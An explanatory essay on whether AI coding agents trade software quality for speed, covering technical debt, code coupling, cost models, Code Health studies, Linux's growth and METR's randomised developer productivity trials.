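# Does AI-accelerated coding trade software quality for speed?

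## What is the argument that AI trades software quality for speed?

AI-assisted coding is the use of large language models, programs that generate text and code from written instructions, to write and change software. Early tools suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands over many steps until it finishes a task. Language models now write much of the world's new code, and programmers disagree about how this affects software quality. In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Gergely Orosz (2026) linked daily use of agents to sloppier software, more outages and even slower delivery. Other engineers hold that the same tools make it easier than ever to keep software in good order.

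### One change, from request to repair

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants to let customers use two discount codes on an order instead of one. A developer gets the request and opens the codebase, the text files that hold the program's instructions. Martin Fowler (2019), in *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?*, an essay for non-programmers, points out that programmers spend most of their time modifying existing code, so the first job is to work out where the new feature fits.

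How hard that is depends on the system's architecture, meaning what parts it has and which parts depend on which. If the shop's checkout page, invoice and refund page all use one part to calculate prices, the developer changes the calculation in one place. If each has its own copy of the calculation, changing one copy forces changes to the other two, and the developer may not know that those copies exist. Coupling is the degree to which changing one part forces changes in others.

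The developer writes the change, or has an agent write it, and submits it as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before anyone merges it into the shared code. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI-assisted coding, now makes most changes through pull requests that the agents Claude Code and Codex open. In code review, a colleague reads the pull request for mistakes and for design that will cause trouble later. Automated tools can also check the code. A static analysis tool reads code without running it and issues a static analysis warning for each possible problem, such as a value that the program calculates and never uses. Other tools score code complexity, meaning how many branches and nested conditions a reader must follow. Cyclomatic complexity goes up with every "if", and cognitive complexity goes up further when one "if" is inside another. A warning or a high score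 is a reason to look at the code, but often nothing is wrong.

The team then writes tests, small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. One test might check that two 10% codes bring a $100 order down to $81, or to $80 if both discounts apply to the original price. The owner did not say which, so somebody has to ask. The team also reruns its older tests to see whether the change broke anything that used to work, which programmers call regression testing. The IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2024) repeats computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain. In the shop, nobody wrote a test for refunds on orders with two codes.

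The team then releases, or "deploys", the new version to the computers that serve customers. Throughput is how much finished change a team delivers to users in a given time. Writing more code does not necessarily raise it, since a pull request delivers nothing while it waits for review. Delivery instability is how often released changes fail or need unplanned repair. Nathen Harvey's *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* sets out standard measures for both from DORA, a research programme at Google. The throughput measures are the time from recording a change to deploying it, the frequency of deployments, and the time a team takes to recover from a failed deployment. The instability measures are the share of deployments that need immediate intervention and the share that are unplanned and made in response to an incident.

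A week later, a customer returns an order and the shop refunds too much because the refund page still subtracts only one discount code. This is a defect, a fault that makes software behave wrongly. The developer ships an emergency fix, which counts as an unplanned deployment, and also rewrites last week's checkout lines so that both pages calculate the same way. Those lines count as code churn, which is code that someone rewrites or deletes soon after adding it.

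### What "quality" covers

The excessive refund is a defect that a user encountered. If the new version had crashed the checkout and the team had withdrawn it within five minutes, that would have been a failure at release, even if no customer had noticed. The three copies of the price calculation are a separate problem of maintainability, which is how easily and safely developers can understand and change code later. The shop worked perfectly with those copies until someone asked for a second discount code.

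Fowler illustrates the difference with two imaginary apps that predict flight delays. They look and work the same and have equally few defects, but one has tidy code and costs $10, while the other has messy code and costs $6. Customers have no reason to pay the extra $4. Some months later, the tidy app gains new features every week while the messy app's owner struggles to release even one, and its customers leave. So software can do well on one kind of quality and badly on another for quite a while. The claim about AI concerns all three kinds, but the argument that the damage grows over time rests mainly on maintainability, which users cannot see.

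### What technical debt was meant to buy

The usual metaphor for poor maintainability, debt, comes from Ward Cunningham, who worked on a program for managing short-term investments. Because the market kept changing, his team grew the product from a working prototype and repeatedly rewrote mature parts instead of designing everything in advance. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) compared shipping the first version of any code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development if the team promptly repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise, every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, which can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

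People have often misread what the loan was for. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video, Cunningham says that rushing software out was a way to get experience with it. The team then repaid the loan by refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does, until the program looked as if they had understood the problem all along. Cunningham rejects the idea that the metaphor excuses writing bad code now and fixing it later. He says code should be as clean as the team's present understanding allows, because otherwise it is too hard to refactor and the loan never gets repaid. He considers this method central to Extreme Programming, one of the "agile" methods for building software in short cycles.

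Most programmers now use "technical debt" more loosely, to mean the extra future work that comes from code that was quick to write but is hard to change, whatever the reason for the hurry. *Technical Debt* (Fowler, 2019) gives an invented example. A feature that would take four days in a clear codebase takes six in a confusing one, and the two extra days are the interest. Cleaning up the code takes five days, which is the principal. For a single feature, leaving the code as it is takes less time, six days against nine. For three features, cleaning up first takes slightly less time, 17 days against 18. Unlike interest on a bank loan, which builds up over time, the extra work arises only when somebody changes the code. If AI leads a team to change its code more often, the team will face that extra work more often too.

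Cunningham's narrower meaning raises a question about what a team learns when an agent writes the first version. If nobody reads the code closely, the team still learns how users react, but it may learn very little about its own program. According to Fowler's *Fragments* (2026), the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls a team's fading shared understanding of its system cognitive debt, and separates it from technical debt, which is in the code. Storey's third category, intent debt, covers goals and constraints that nobody wrote down properly.

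### The argument in five steps

1. AI produces code faster.
2. Review and testing do not speed up equally.
3. More flaws therefore enter the codebase, some of them defects and some of them poor structure.
4. Flaws and poor structure make later changes slower and riskier.
5. The early gain in speed therefore shrinks or reverses.

Addy Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, recalls that review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, and that reviewers learned how the system fitted together along the way. Agents upset that balance by writing code faster than people can review it. Fowler (2026), in the July *Fragments*, listed the findings of a 2026 retreat on the future of software development, including that checking code has replaced writing it as the bottleneck. A team in that position can let pull requests queue, so throughput hardly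 rises, or approve them with less scrutiny, so more flaws get through.

William Angel (2026), in *Superhuman AI coding still makes software worse*, argues that AI coding increases the number of defects even if the AI makes fewer errors per change than a person. If a developer makes ten changes a week and one in ten causes a defect, that is one defect a week. An AI with half that error rate that makes a hundred changes a week causes five. The arithmetic is right, but it shows less than the title suggests, because each change is safer and users get ten times as many. The extra defects become a problem if the team cannot fix five with the effort it used to spend on one. Angel grants that AI can also fix bugs, but says the fixing uses up part of the gain.

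Structure suffers in a different way, according to the developer Mario Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*. An agent sees only part of a large codebase, so it misses code that it could have reused and writes the same thing again. In the shop, that would be a fourth copy of the price calculation. People do this too, but slowly, and sooner or later the mess annoys someone enough to clean it up. When many agents work and nobody reads the result, nobody gets annoyed until a new feature will not go in. These are compounding errors: mistakes that raise the chance or cost of later mistakes because later work builds on them. (Zechner says plainly that the evidence for all this is anecdotal.)

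The claim that messy code slows developers down is much older than AI. Fowler argues that developers take longer to understand muddled code and are more likely to make mistakes in it, and that any mistakes they miss become defects to repair later. The effort needed to make a change also tends to grow faster than the codebase, because the number of ways parts can affect each other grows faster than the number of parts.

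*You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, by James Shore, models how maintenance can erase a gain in coding speed. It assumes that every month of coding creates ten days of maintenance over the following year and five days in each year after that. Without AI, such a team spends more than half its time on maintenance after about two and a half years. Suppose that at the three-year mark the team adopts a tool that doubles both its output and the maintenance each piece of code needs. Each month of new work then creates four times as much maintenance as before. After about five months the team is back at its old pace, and then it drops below where it would have been without the tool. Even if AI-written code is no harder to maintain than the team's own, the gain runs out after about 19 months. Shore concludes that to keep the gain, a team that writes twice as much code needs code that takes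 half as much work to maintain.

Shore's inputs are made up, as he more or less admits, and the general shape of his result depends heavily on the assumption that AI speeds up writing code but not maintaining it. The team also has more to maintain partly because it has delivered more, and its customers may think the extra software is worth the extra maintenance.

### The opposing case

Engineers who disagree say maintenance doesn't have to stay slow. Willison writes in *AI should help us produce better code* that "shipping worse code with agents is a choice". Much technical debt survives because the repair is simple but tedious: renaming a concept everywhere, merging functions that do nearly the same thing, or splitting up a file of several thousand lines. An agent can do this work in the background and open a pull request for the developer to accept or discard. The team can spend the time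 it saves on tests and refactoring. Willison adds that some of the worst debt comes from poor design choices, and that prototypes take so little effort to build with agents that a team can try several designs before committing to one.

AI may also make messy code less of a burden. Shore mentions developers who say that agents help them understand large systems. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* suggests that a model could replace a feature, along with its debt, by regenerating it from scratch whenever someone needs it changed. Charlie Graham, in *Stop worrying about technical debt*, advises founders to ship the AI's best attempt, learn from real users, and have AI clean up or replace the messy parts while the team builds the next feature. That is close to Cunningham's original bargain, except that AI makes the later cleanup easier. Jesse Duffield (2026), in *Negative-interest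 tech debt*, goes further: if models improve fast enough, a bad design decision may be easier to undo in six months than today, even after more code has come to depend on it. Duffield calls this a gamble, because a team that mistimes it could end up unable to ship anything new.

All of this depends on agents being good at repairing large, messy codebases, and Zechner doubts that they are. The bigger the codebase, the less of the relevant code an agent finds, so it cleans up with the same partial view it had when it made the mess. Kakkar observes that removing duplicate code now takes little labour, but that helps only teams that slow down long enough to do it. Kakkar also thinks that code a person can hold in their head is easier for an agent to work on. If so, maintainability still matters even in a codebase that people rarely read.

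### What evidence would count

| Step | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faster code | Developers finish comparable tasks sooner when chance decides who may use AI | No saving once prompting, waiting and correcting count |
| 2. Checking lags | Pull requests wait longer or get less scrutiny | Releases rise in step with code, and reviewers look just as hard |
| 3. More flaws | More defects, failed releases and duplicated code | These stay level while output grows |
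| 4. Later changes suffer | Similar changes take longer and break more often in messy code | Agents do equally well in tidy and messy code |
| 5. The gain fades | Throughput jumps after a team adopts AI, then falls back | Throughput stays up for a year or more, and maintainability holds |

How fast individuals write code is weak evidence of how well their team performs. Rachel Stephens (2025), in *DORA 2025*, warns against assuming that more productive individuals automatically make a more productive system. The consultancy Thoughtworks suggests tracking whether changes reach users sooner and more often, and treating a rising rework rate as an early warning of technical debt.

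Measuring flaws is also tricky. A codebase that doubles in size will probably collect more warnings even if its code is no worse line for line, so researchers need the total to estimate the team's repair work and the rate to judge whether AI writes worse code. Measuring throughput is even harder. Fowler maintains that nobody can measure how much functionality a software team delivers, and the usual substitutes, such as pull requests merged or lines written, can rise simply because people split the same work into smaller pieces or write longer code. An experiment that lasts an afternoon also cannot catch a slowdown that takes months to appear. The fourth step is the easiest to examine without waiting for AI's effects, because programmers were making codebases hard to change for decades before language models could write code.

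## Why does a badly structured codebase become so hard to change?

The fourth step of the argument against AI coding rests on an older belief that in a messy program, the effort needed to make a change grows faster than the program does. Programmers usually call this growth "non-linear", often meaning little more than "fast". More precisely, the fear is that doubling the program's size more than doubles the effort, where linear growth would only double it. Whether that happens depends a good deal on how the parts of the program connect.

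### Counting the connections

In a program with n parts, any part could affect any other, so there are n(n−1)/2 pairs of parts that could interact. A program with 40 parts has 780 such pairs, and one with 80 parts has 3,160, about four times as many.

The 40 parts can instead be sorted into eight groups of five, with each group dealing with the others only as a whole, through a fixed set of requests. Programmers call such a group a module and its fixed set of requests an interface. Each group contains 10 pairs of parts, which makes 80 across the eight groups, and there are 28 pairs of groups. The total is 108 pairs instead of 780.

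Grouping slows the growth in connections but doesn't quite stop it. Eighty parts in 16 groups have 280 pairs, 2.6 times the 108 pairs for 40 parts. To slow the growth further, the team has to group the groups. If every four modules form a larger unit, and those units also connect to each other only as wholes, 40 parts have 93 pairs and 80 parts have 190. Connections then grow almost in proportion to size, as long as everyone respects the boundaries.

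No real program has all of these possible connections. The count better reflects how many a developer must rule out, because when any part can access any other, someone who changes one part cannot assume that the other 39 are unaffected.

Researchers can also count the connections that exist. In *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2007) did this for a commercial product to find out whether modular designs are easier to develop further. According to *Empirical evidence for code modularity*, a programmer's summary of their work, they list every file along both the rows and the columns of a table and put a 1 wherever one file depends on another. Multiplying the table by itself then reveals indirect dependencies. If the checkout page uses the pricing code and the pricing code uses a table of exchange rates, a mistake in the exchange rates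 can break the checkout, although the checkout's code never mentions them. The summary's lesson from the product's 15 years is that developers can reverse most engineering decisions, but the way they divide a program into components tends to stay.

### One change, two versions of the shop

Suppose the online shop wants to start selling in euros. In a tightly coupled version of its software, the database stores every price as a bare number, which every part of the program treats as dollars. The developer starts with the checkout page, then finds that the invoice prints its own dollar sign. The refund page has to include the currency in its request to the bank. The delivery code offers free shipping on orders over 50, so someone has to decide the threshold for orders in euros. The loyalty scheme awards a point per dollar, so it now awards a point per euro, even though nobody chose that rate.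 The monthly sales report adds $80 and €80 to get 160 without converting either amount.

That is six places for one change, each with its own way of handling prices, and the developer has to understand all six.

In a modular version, a single pricing module stores each amount together with its currency. The rest of the code never uses the stored number directly. It calls the module to get a finished result, such as text to print, a sum to refund or a total in dollars for the report. The developer can then change how the module stores and converts money while leaving most of the other code as it was. The owner still has to decide about loyalty points, but the question comes up where the developer can see it. According to Fowler, a developer working on a well-divided program of 500,000 lines can find the few hundred lines they need to read in a couple of modules.

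The modular shop copes well only because somebody guessed that the way it represents money might change. David Parnas, a pioneer of software design, began recommending this kind of guess in the 1970s, under the name "information hiding". The designer lists the kinds of change a product is likely to need and confines each one to a small amount of code. Parnas concedes in *Software Aging* that nobody can make everything equally easy to change. If the owner had asked for monthly subscriptions instead of euros, the pricing module might have helped very little, because a subscription also affects stock, delivery and customer accounts. So how good a structure is depends on which changes come, and a team can divide its program carefully but in the wrong places.

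### How a missed connection becomes a defect

In the tightly coupled shop, the developer has to find all six places, and missing one creates a defect. If a careful developer has a 90% chance of finding each place, independently of the others, the chance of finding all six is only about 53%. The 90% figure is invented, and tests would catch some of the misses. But people write tests for the connections they know about, and most of the trouble comes from unknown ones.

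A "code smell" is a pattern in code that suggests trouble. In the smell called "shotgun surgery", a single change requires small edits scattered all over the program. *Increasing, not Diminishing* (Borg, Pruvost and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of three versions of Eclipse, a widely used program for writing software, in which code with this smell was more prone to defects after release.

Duplicated logic, like the shop's copied price calculation, is worse, because nothing in one copy points to the others. If a developer corrects only one copy, anyone who compares them later cannot tell whether the difference is deliberate. Parnas describes the same problem at the scale of whole products. During good years, a company lets one program split into many versions, each built on slightly different assumptions. Developers must then make every change many times, and the nearly identical versions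 confuse them. Merging the versions can take years, and customers keep asking for fixes in the meantime.

Repairs can go wrong in the same way as new features. According to Parnas, observers in the industry's early years knew of systems in which correcting one error introduced, on average, more than one new error. If each repair introduces half an error on average, eliminating one defect takes an average of two repairs. At nine-tenths of an error, it takes ten. At one or more, the repairs never end, and Parnas reports that owners in that position often had to abandon the product or at least stop fixing it. Most software is presumably nowhere near that point, but a program that drifts towards it gets worse slowly for a long time and then very quickly.

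### Why structure decays

*Software Aging*, a 1994 lecture by Parnas, says that programs age either because nobody updates them as users come to expect more, or because people change them without understanding their design, which Parnas calls "ignorant surgery". Each of these uninformed changes breaks one of the original rules, so the next developer has to know both the rule and the exception. After enough of them, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program. The coding agent that Zechner complains about fits this description rather well, since it edits a large codebase after seeing only part of it.

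A badly structured codebase also grows, because developers find it easier to add new code than to adapt old code that nobody understands. As it grows, a change that once meant editing one or two sections means editing many. Developers also feel too rushed to update the documentation, which makes the next change even harder.

Parnas thinks this aging is inevitable because designers can predict future changes only roughly, but that teams can slow it and sometimes reverse it. They can restore some structure with every change and have each design reviewed by someone responsible for the product's long-term future. In one case, Parnas asked an undergraduate to document a program that no longer worked. The student had to read every routine closely, suggested some changes, and got the program running again. In the lecture, Parnas argues from long experience and gives no measurements.

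Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who began studying the growth of large programs around 1970, tried to be more exact with his laws of software evolution, which he based on case studies of several large systems. According to Godfrey and Tu's *Evolution in Open Source Software*, the most relevant law here is that adding new code gets harder as a system grows, unless the team takes explicit steps to reorganise the design. Another law is that the effort a team spends on each release stays roughly constant. If both are right, each release should add less than the one before. Lehman and his colleague Władysław Turski proposed a specific curve in which growth is inversely proportional to the square of the system's size. A system that doubled in size would then grow a quarter as fast, and one that started from almost nothing would need about eight times as many releases in total to get twice as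 big.

The word "unless" makes Lehman's law hard to test. A system that slows down fits the law, but so may one that doesn't, because the team may have reorganised the design. The growth curve is easier to test, and Godfrey and Tu tested it on Linux.

### The design stamina hypothesis

Fowler's design stamina hypothesis is the best-known picture of the practical version of this belief. In *Breaking Up the Behemoth*, the software design writer Sandi Metz describes its graph, which plots cumulative functionality against time for two teams. The team that neglects design climbs quickly at first and then flattens out. The team that looks after its design starts more slowly but keeps climbing and eventually overtakes the other. Until then, neglecting design is faster, so a team building something it will throw away next week may be right to neglect it.

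Whether poor code saves time depends on when the lines on Fowler's graph cross. Fowler estimates that poor code slows developers down significantly within a few weeks, based on the opinions of skilled developers Fowler knows. The graph has no data behind it because Fowler sees no way to measure a team's output, and Fowler calls it a "pseudo-graph" and a "hypothesis".

Shore's maintenance model assumes a similar slowdown, but in *AoAD2 Chapter*, a handbook chapter on design, Shore admits to knowing of no good studies showing that change gets more expensive over time. In Shore's experience, continually improving a design as the program grows can even lower the cost of change. Experience like this deserves some weight because it comes from people who have watched many projects closely. But developers who write and read about design, like those Fowler was asking, are likely to be the ones who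 care about it most.

### How steep is the curve?

The best-known formula with a non-linear cost in it is the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, published it in 1981 in the book *Software Engineering Economics*, as the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* records. Boehm fitted it to 63 projects at the engineering company TRW, so that managers could estimate the effort a project would take from its expected size:

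effort = a × size^b

Size is in thousands of lines of code and effort in staff-months. If b were 1, effort would be proportional to size. The lecture slides *Constructive Cost Model* list the published values for three kinds of project, and the last column here is calculated from the exponents.

| Kind of project | Lines of code | a | b | Effort for ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic: small, stable, little innovation | 2,000–50,000 | 2.4 | 1.05 | 11 times |
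| Semi-detached: medium size, moderate time pressure | 50,000–300,000 | 3.0 | 1.12 | 13 times |
| Embedded: large team, complex, severe constraints | over 300,000 | 3.6 | 1.20 | 16 times |

The formula gives about 3,400 staff-months for an embedded project of 300,000 lines and about 53,600 for one of three million lines, which is 16 times the effort for ten times the code. Each thousand lines takes about 11 staff-months in the smaller project and 18 in the larger.

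So the curve does bend, but not by much. If effort followed the number of possible pairs, b would be close to 2, and ten times the size would take about a hundred times the effort. Even the steepest published exponent is a long way from that. (People also like to call the cost of messy code "exponential", which would mean that it doubles every time the program grows by some fixed amount. COCOMO has nothing of the kind in it.)

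Boehm's COCOMO data also cannot support the claim that neglected code gets steadily more expensive. They compare projects of different sizes, and do not follow a single codebase as it ages or distinguish tidy code from messy code. Larger projects have more people to coordinate, which takes time however good the code is. The estimate also depends heavily on the kind of project. At 200,000 lines, the formula gives 626 staff-months for an organic project and about 2,080 for an embedded one.

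### Defects and delays in messy files

The most cited evidence about structure itself comes from *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022), which examined 30,737 files from 39 companies' codebases, covering six to twelve months of work on each. CodeScene, a commercial tool, gave every file a Code Health score from 1 to 10, based on code smells such as duplication and overlong functions. The researchers matched the files to each team's records of bugs and other tasks, and measured how long the tasks stayed in development.

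| | Healthy (8 or more) | Warning (4 to 8) | Alert (below 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of files | 89.0% | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| Average defects per file | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.70 |
| Average time per task | 5.4 days | 9.7 days | 12.2 days |
| Longest task per file, on average | 10 days | 24 days | 90 days |

The worst files had 15 times as many defects as the healthy ones, and tasks in them took 124% longer. The last row may be the most alarming for anyone planning a project, because a manager can allow for work that always takes twice as long more easily than for the occasional task that takes three months.

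The factor of 15 needs some care because Tornhill and Borg counted defects per file, not per line, and a file that scores badly is probably also long. Fowler, in a 2024 note added to the earlier essay, reports the result as 15 times the defect density, which the per-file counts don't support. Files that developers change often also have more chances to pick up defects, whatever their structure. The alert category contains only 350 files, or 1% of the total. Multiplying the average defects per file by the number of files in each category puts about 12% of all defects in those 350 and about 62% in the healthy files.

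Tornhill and Borg acknowledge that while poor code may lead to defects, a long run of hurried bug fixes may also ruin the code. They suggest randomised trials to separate cause from effect. Tornhill works for CodeScene, and all the companies in the study were its customers.

Two years later, Borg and colleagues merged this data with a similar set, giving 46,211 files from 79 projects, and tested whether the relationship was a straight line or a curve. On the curve they fitted, average defects fall as scores rise from 1 to 5, hardly change between 5 and 8, and fall again above 8. Development time falls steadily from a score of 4 upwards. In the worst files, though, tasks took less time than in files that scored 3. Borg and colleagues point out that they had few such files, and suggest that developers may rush through code they consider hopeless. If so, some of those quick changes would cause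 defects later.

This is weak evidence for a curve of any shape. Code Health explained 3.8% of the variation in defects between files and 0.6% of the variation in development time. A straight line explained almost as much, 3.2% and 0.5%, and Borg and colleagues chose the curve partly because they expected one. Tornhill and Borg had earlier reported a correlation of −0.58 between a file's score and its average task time, which would amount to about a third of the variation, and it is hard to see how both results can be right. Averages over thousands of files can still differ greatly between high and low scores, but the score is nearly useless for predicting defects or development time in a single file. Nothing in the fitted curves suggests that each further drop in Code Health adds more defects or development time than the last.

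Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. Levén and colleagues, whose work Borg and colleagues describe, had 29 developers extend software with either a lot of technical debt or very little. Those given the high-debt version tended to add more new debt. Bad code can lead to more bad code in this way because people copy what they find or stop caring about code that is already bad. However, the increase was in problems that a static analysis tool detects, and an experiment like this cannot show whether debt keeps growing over years.

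Other results are mixed. Sjøberg and colleagues hired six developers to maintain four Java programs that did the same job but differed in their code. They found that code smells had only limited effects on maintenance effort, and recommended keeping programs small instead. When Soh and colleagues reanalysed the same data by activity, they found that smells did hinder editing and navigating the code, more than file size did. Tornhill and Borg also mention a study by Lenarduzzi and colleagues, who found no evidence that breaking the rules of SonarQube, a popular static analysis tool, affected how long issues took to resolve. Resolution time includes the time an issue spends waiting as well as the time someone spends working on it, which could hide an effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that work goes more slowly in a codebase with more static analysis warnings.

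### Linux kept growing faster

Linux is an operating system whose central program, the kernel, is open source, so anyone may read and change its code. Godfrey and Tu expected its growth to slow, as Lehman had predicted, because its developers were scattered volunteers who did little formal planning. They measured 96 versions of the kernel, from the first official release in March 1994, which had about 165,000 lines of code, to January 2000, when it had more than two million.

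It had sped up. The experimental versions, where developers put new work first, fitted a quadratic curve almost perfectly:

lines = 0.21 × days² + 252 × days + 90,055

Days are counted from the first release, and the line count excludes comments and blank lines. On this curve, the kernel grew by about 250 lines a day at the beginning and by nearly 1,100 a day after 2,000 days. Under Turski's curve, growth would have slowed sharply.

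This was largely because the parts of Linux that were growing were fairly independent of each other. More than 60% of the code consisted of drivers, which operate particular devices such as network cards. Drivers are often complicated, but each is fairly independent of the others and of the rest of the kernel, so someone can write a driver for a new card without understanding the drivers for all the old ones. Much of the remaining code supported particular types of processor, and the code for each type was also mostly separate. The central code that everything relies on stayed small, and any one working copy of Linux used only 15% to 50% of the source files. In the earlier arithmetic, this is like adding more groups of five but rarely adding links between them.

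The growth in lines doesn't show that Linux was easy to change. The number of contributors was also rising, to more than 300 by January 2000, and companies such as IBM were contributing large blocks of finished code. Godfrey and Tu did not measure effort, so the work per line could have increased even as Linux grew faster. Linux also seems unusual, since later comparisons of open-source systems found that many grew at a steady rate and few accelerated. Still, the Linux case rules out the idea that every large program's growth must slow as it gets bigger.

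By contrast, the maintainers of Perl, a programming language also developed in the open, decided at about the same time that its core had become almost unmaintainable and began a massive redesign. Chip Salzenberg, one of the core developers, said that newcomers needed a long initiation before they could make significant changes "without breaking more things than you're adding". Perl was much smaller than Linux, but its problems were in the core, which other code depends on.

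### When the slowdown comes

Linux and Perl together suggest that coupling matters more than size. A program can keep growing quickly if most new code goes into parts that few others depend on. If every new feature involves the same tangled core, the number of places to check grows faster than the program, and developers miss more of them. The essay *Big Ball of Mud* describes the eventual result as a downward spiral in which the system gets harder to understand, maintenance gets more expensive, and the owners may have to abandon it.

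The harm from tangled code also depends on how often people change it and how well they understand it. Borg and colleagues see little value in cleaning up files that nobody touches, however low they score, and advise teams to protect the ones developers edit constantly. The damage Parnas describes comes from people who change a program without knowing its design. A small team that knows its own ugly code well may do fine until its members leave.

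The claim that messy code slows developers down has a convincing mechanism and a fair amount of evidence, most of it correlational. The stronger claim, that the effort of making changes always grows at an increasing rate, lacks this support. Growth does accelerate for the number of possible connections in a program without boundaries, and for repair work when fixes introduce nearly as many errors as they remove. Elsewhere, the measured curves are gentle or too noisy to have a clear shape, and regular refactoring can limit the extra work.

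Everyone in these older studies had to read the code and change it by hand, so the studies cannot show whether an agent's help with reading messy code outweighs the damage from changes that nobody reads.

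## Do developers finish more work when they use AI?

AI can trade quality for speed only if it speeds up development. Few people doubt that AI produces code faster, but it is less clear whether developers finish more work. Published estimates range from 19% slower to several times as productive, and much of that variation comes from what researchers counted.

### Lines, commits and pull requests

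Lines of code are easy to count but a poor measure of finished work. The total goes up when an agent adds a fourth copy of the online shop's price calculation and down when a developer merges the copies into one, although merging them helps the shop more. A developer may also spend all day looking for a fault that takes one line to fix.

A commit is a recorded set of code changes with a short description. Developers decide how often to make one. An agent working alone may record a dozen commits for a task where a person would have recorded two. Some teams combine a week of commits into one before merging.

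A merged pull request is closer to finished work because someone has accepted the change into the shared code. But one feature can be split across several pull requests, and a spelling correction counts the same as a new payment system. The count also leaves out useful work that produces no code, such as reviewing a colleague's changes or asking a shop owner how two discount codes should combine.

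The answer can depend heavily on the measure used, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's records and public activity to identify who had adopted which AI tools, then compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

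| What they counted | Output after adopting the tools, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI appears to nearly triple a developer's output when output is measured in commits. The gain is 30% when it is measured in releases, which are packaged versions of a program with their own version numbers. Counting releases can understate the gain, since a developer may put more into each one instead of releasing more often.

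Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so because they were about to start a big project. Demirer and colleagues matched people on their previous 12 weeks of activity to reduce this problem, but they could not match people on their plans. Most of their data come from public projects, not from software that companies write for themselves.

### METR's coin-flip trial

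One way to avoid the counting problem is to fix the tasks in advance, randomly choose which ones developers may use AI for, and time them all. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a trial between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

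The 16 participants worked on large, well-known open-source projects, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years and made about 1,500 commits to it. Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task.

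If the flip allowed AI, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Otherwise, the developer had to work without generative AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Each change went through the project's normal review, and the developer reported the time spent on it before and after that review. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

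They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. With AI allowed, tasks took 19% longer. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. (The raw gap was 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be a little harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% corrects for that.)

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers also wrongly predicted cuts, of 39% and 38%. The developers predicted quite well which tasks would take longer, but they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

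The developers in the trial also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take when they could use AI. A line count would therefore have shown a large gain, even though the developers slowed down.

The screen recordings show where some of the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown:

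- Developers were too optimistic about AI and kept using it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better.
- The codebases were large and old.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked knowledge about the project that nobody had written down.

The trial was too small to measure how much each of these contributed. The last three fit Zechner's complaint about agents in large codebases.

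The result covers 16 developers working on code they knew very well, with tools that are now old. Becker and colleagues warned that it might not hold for new projects, unfamiliar codebases or better models. The choice of tasks may also have hidden some of AI's benefit. One participant, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, held back tasks that felt especially important or daunting because they might have had to do them without AI.

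### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, in which 57 developers, including ten from the original trial, did more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). An 18% time saving would let a developer do about 22% more tasks in the same hours. Both intervals include no effect, but the estimates now point towards a speedup, whereas the original trial found a slowdown.

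METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, since the coin flip would assign half their tasks to the no-AI group. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. Another finished none of their no-AI tasks. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

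The missing people and tasks are likely to be the ones for which AI helps most, so METR thinks its figures probably understate the speedup. It also calls them "only very weak evidence" of the speedup's size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the same data and finds speedups of 5% to 25%. The higher figures come from assumptions its author chose to favour large speedups, to see how much the missing people and tasks might have lowered the estimates.

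Task times had also become harder to measure because some developers started an agent and worked on something else while it ran. Some also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. If so, the measured times compare work of slightly different quality.

METR is redesigning the experiment. It may run shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay, or give everybody the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, but then even more AI enthusiasts might refuse to join.

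### Nineteen days without Fable 5

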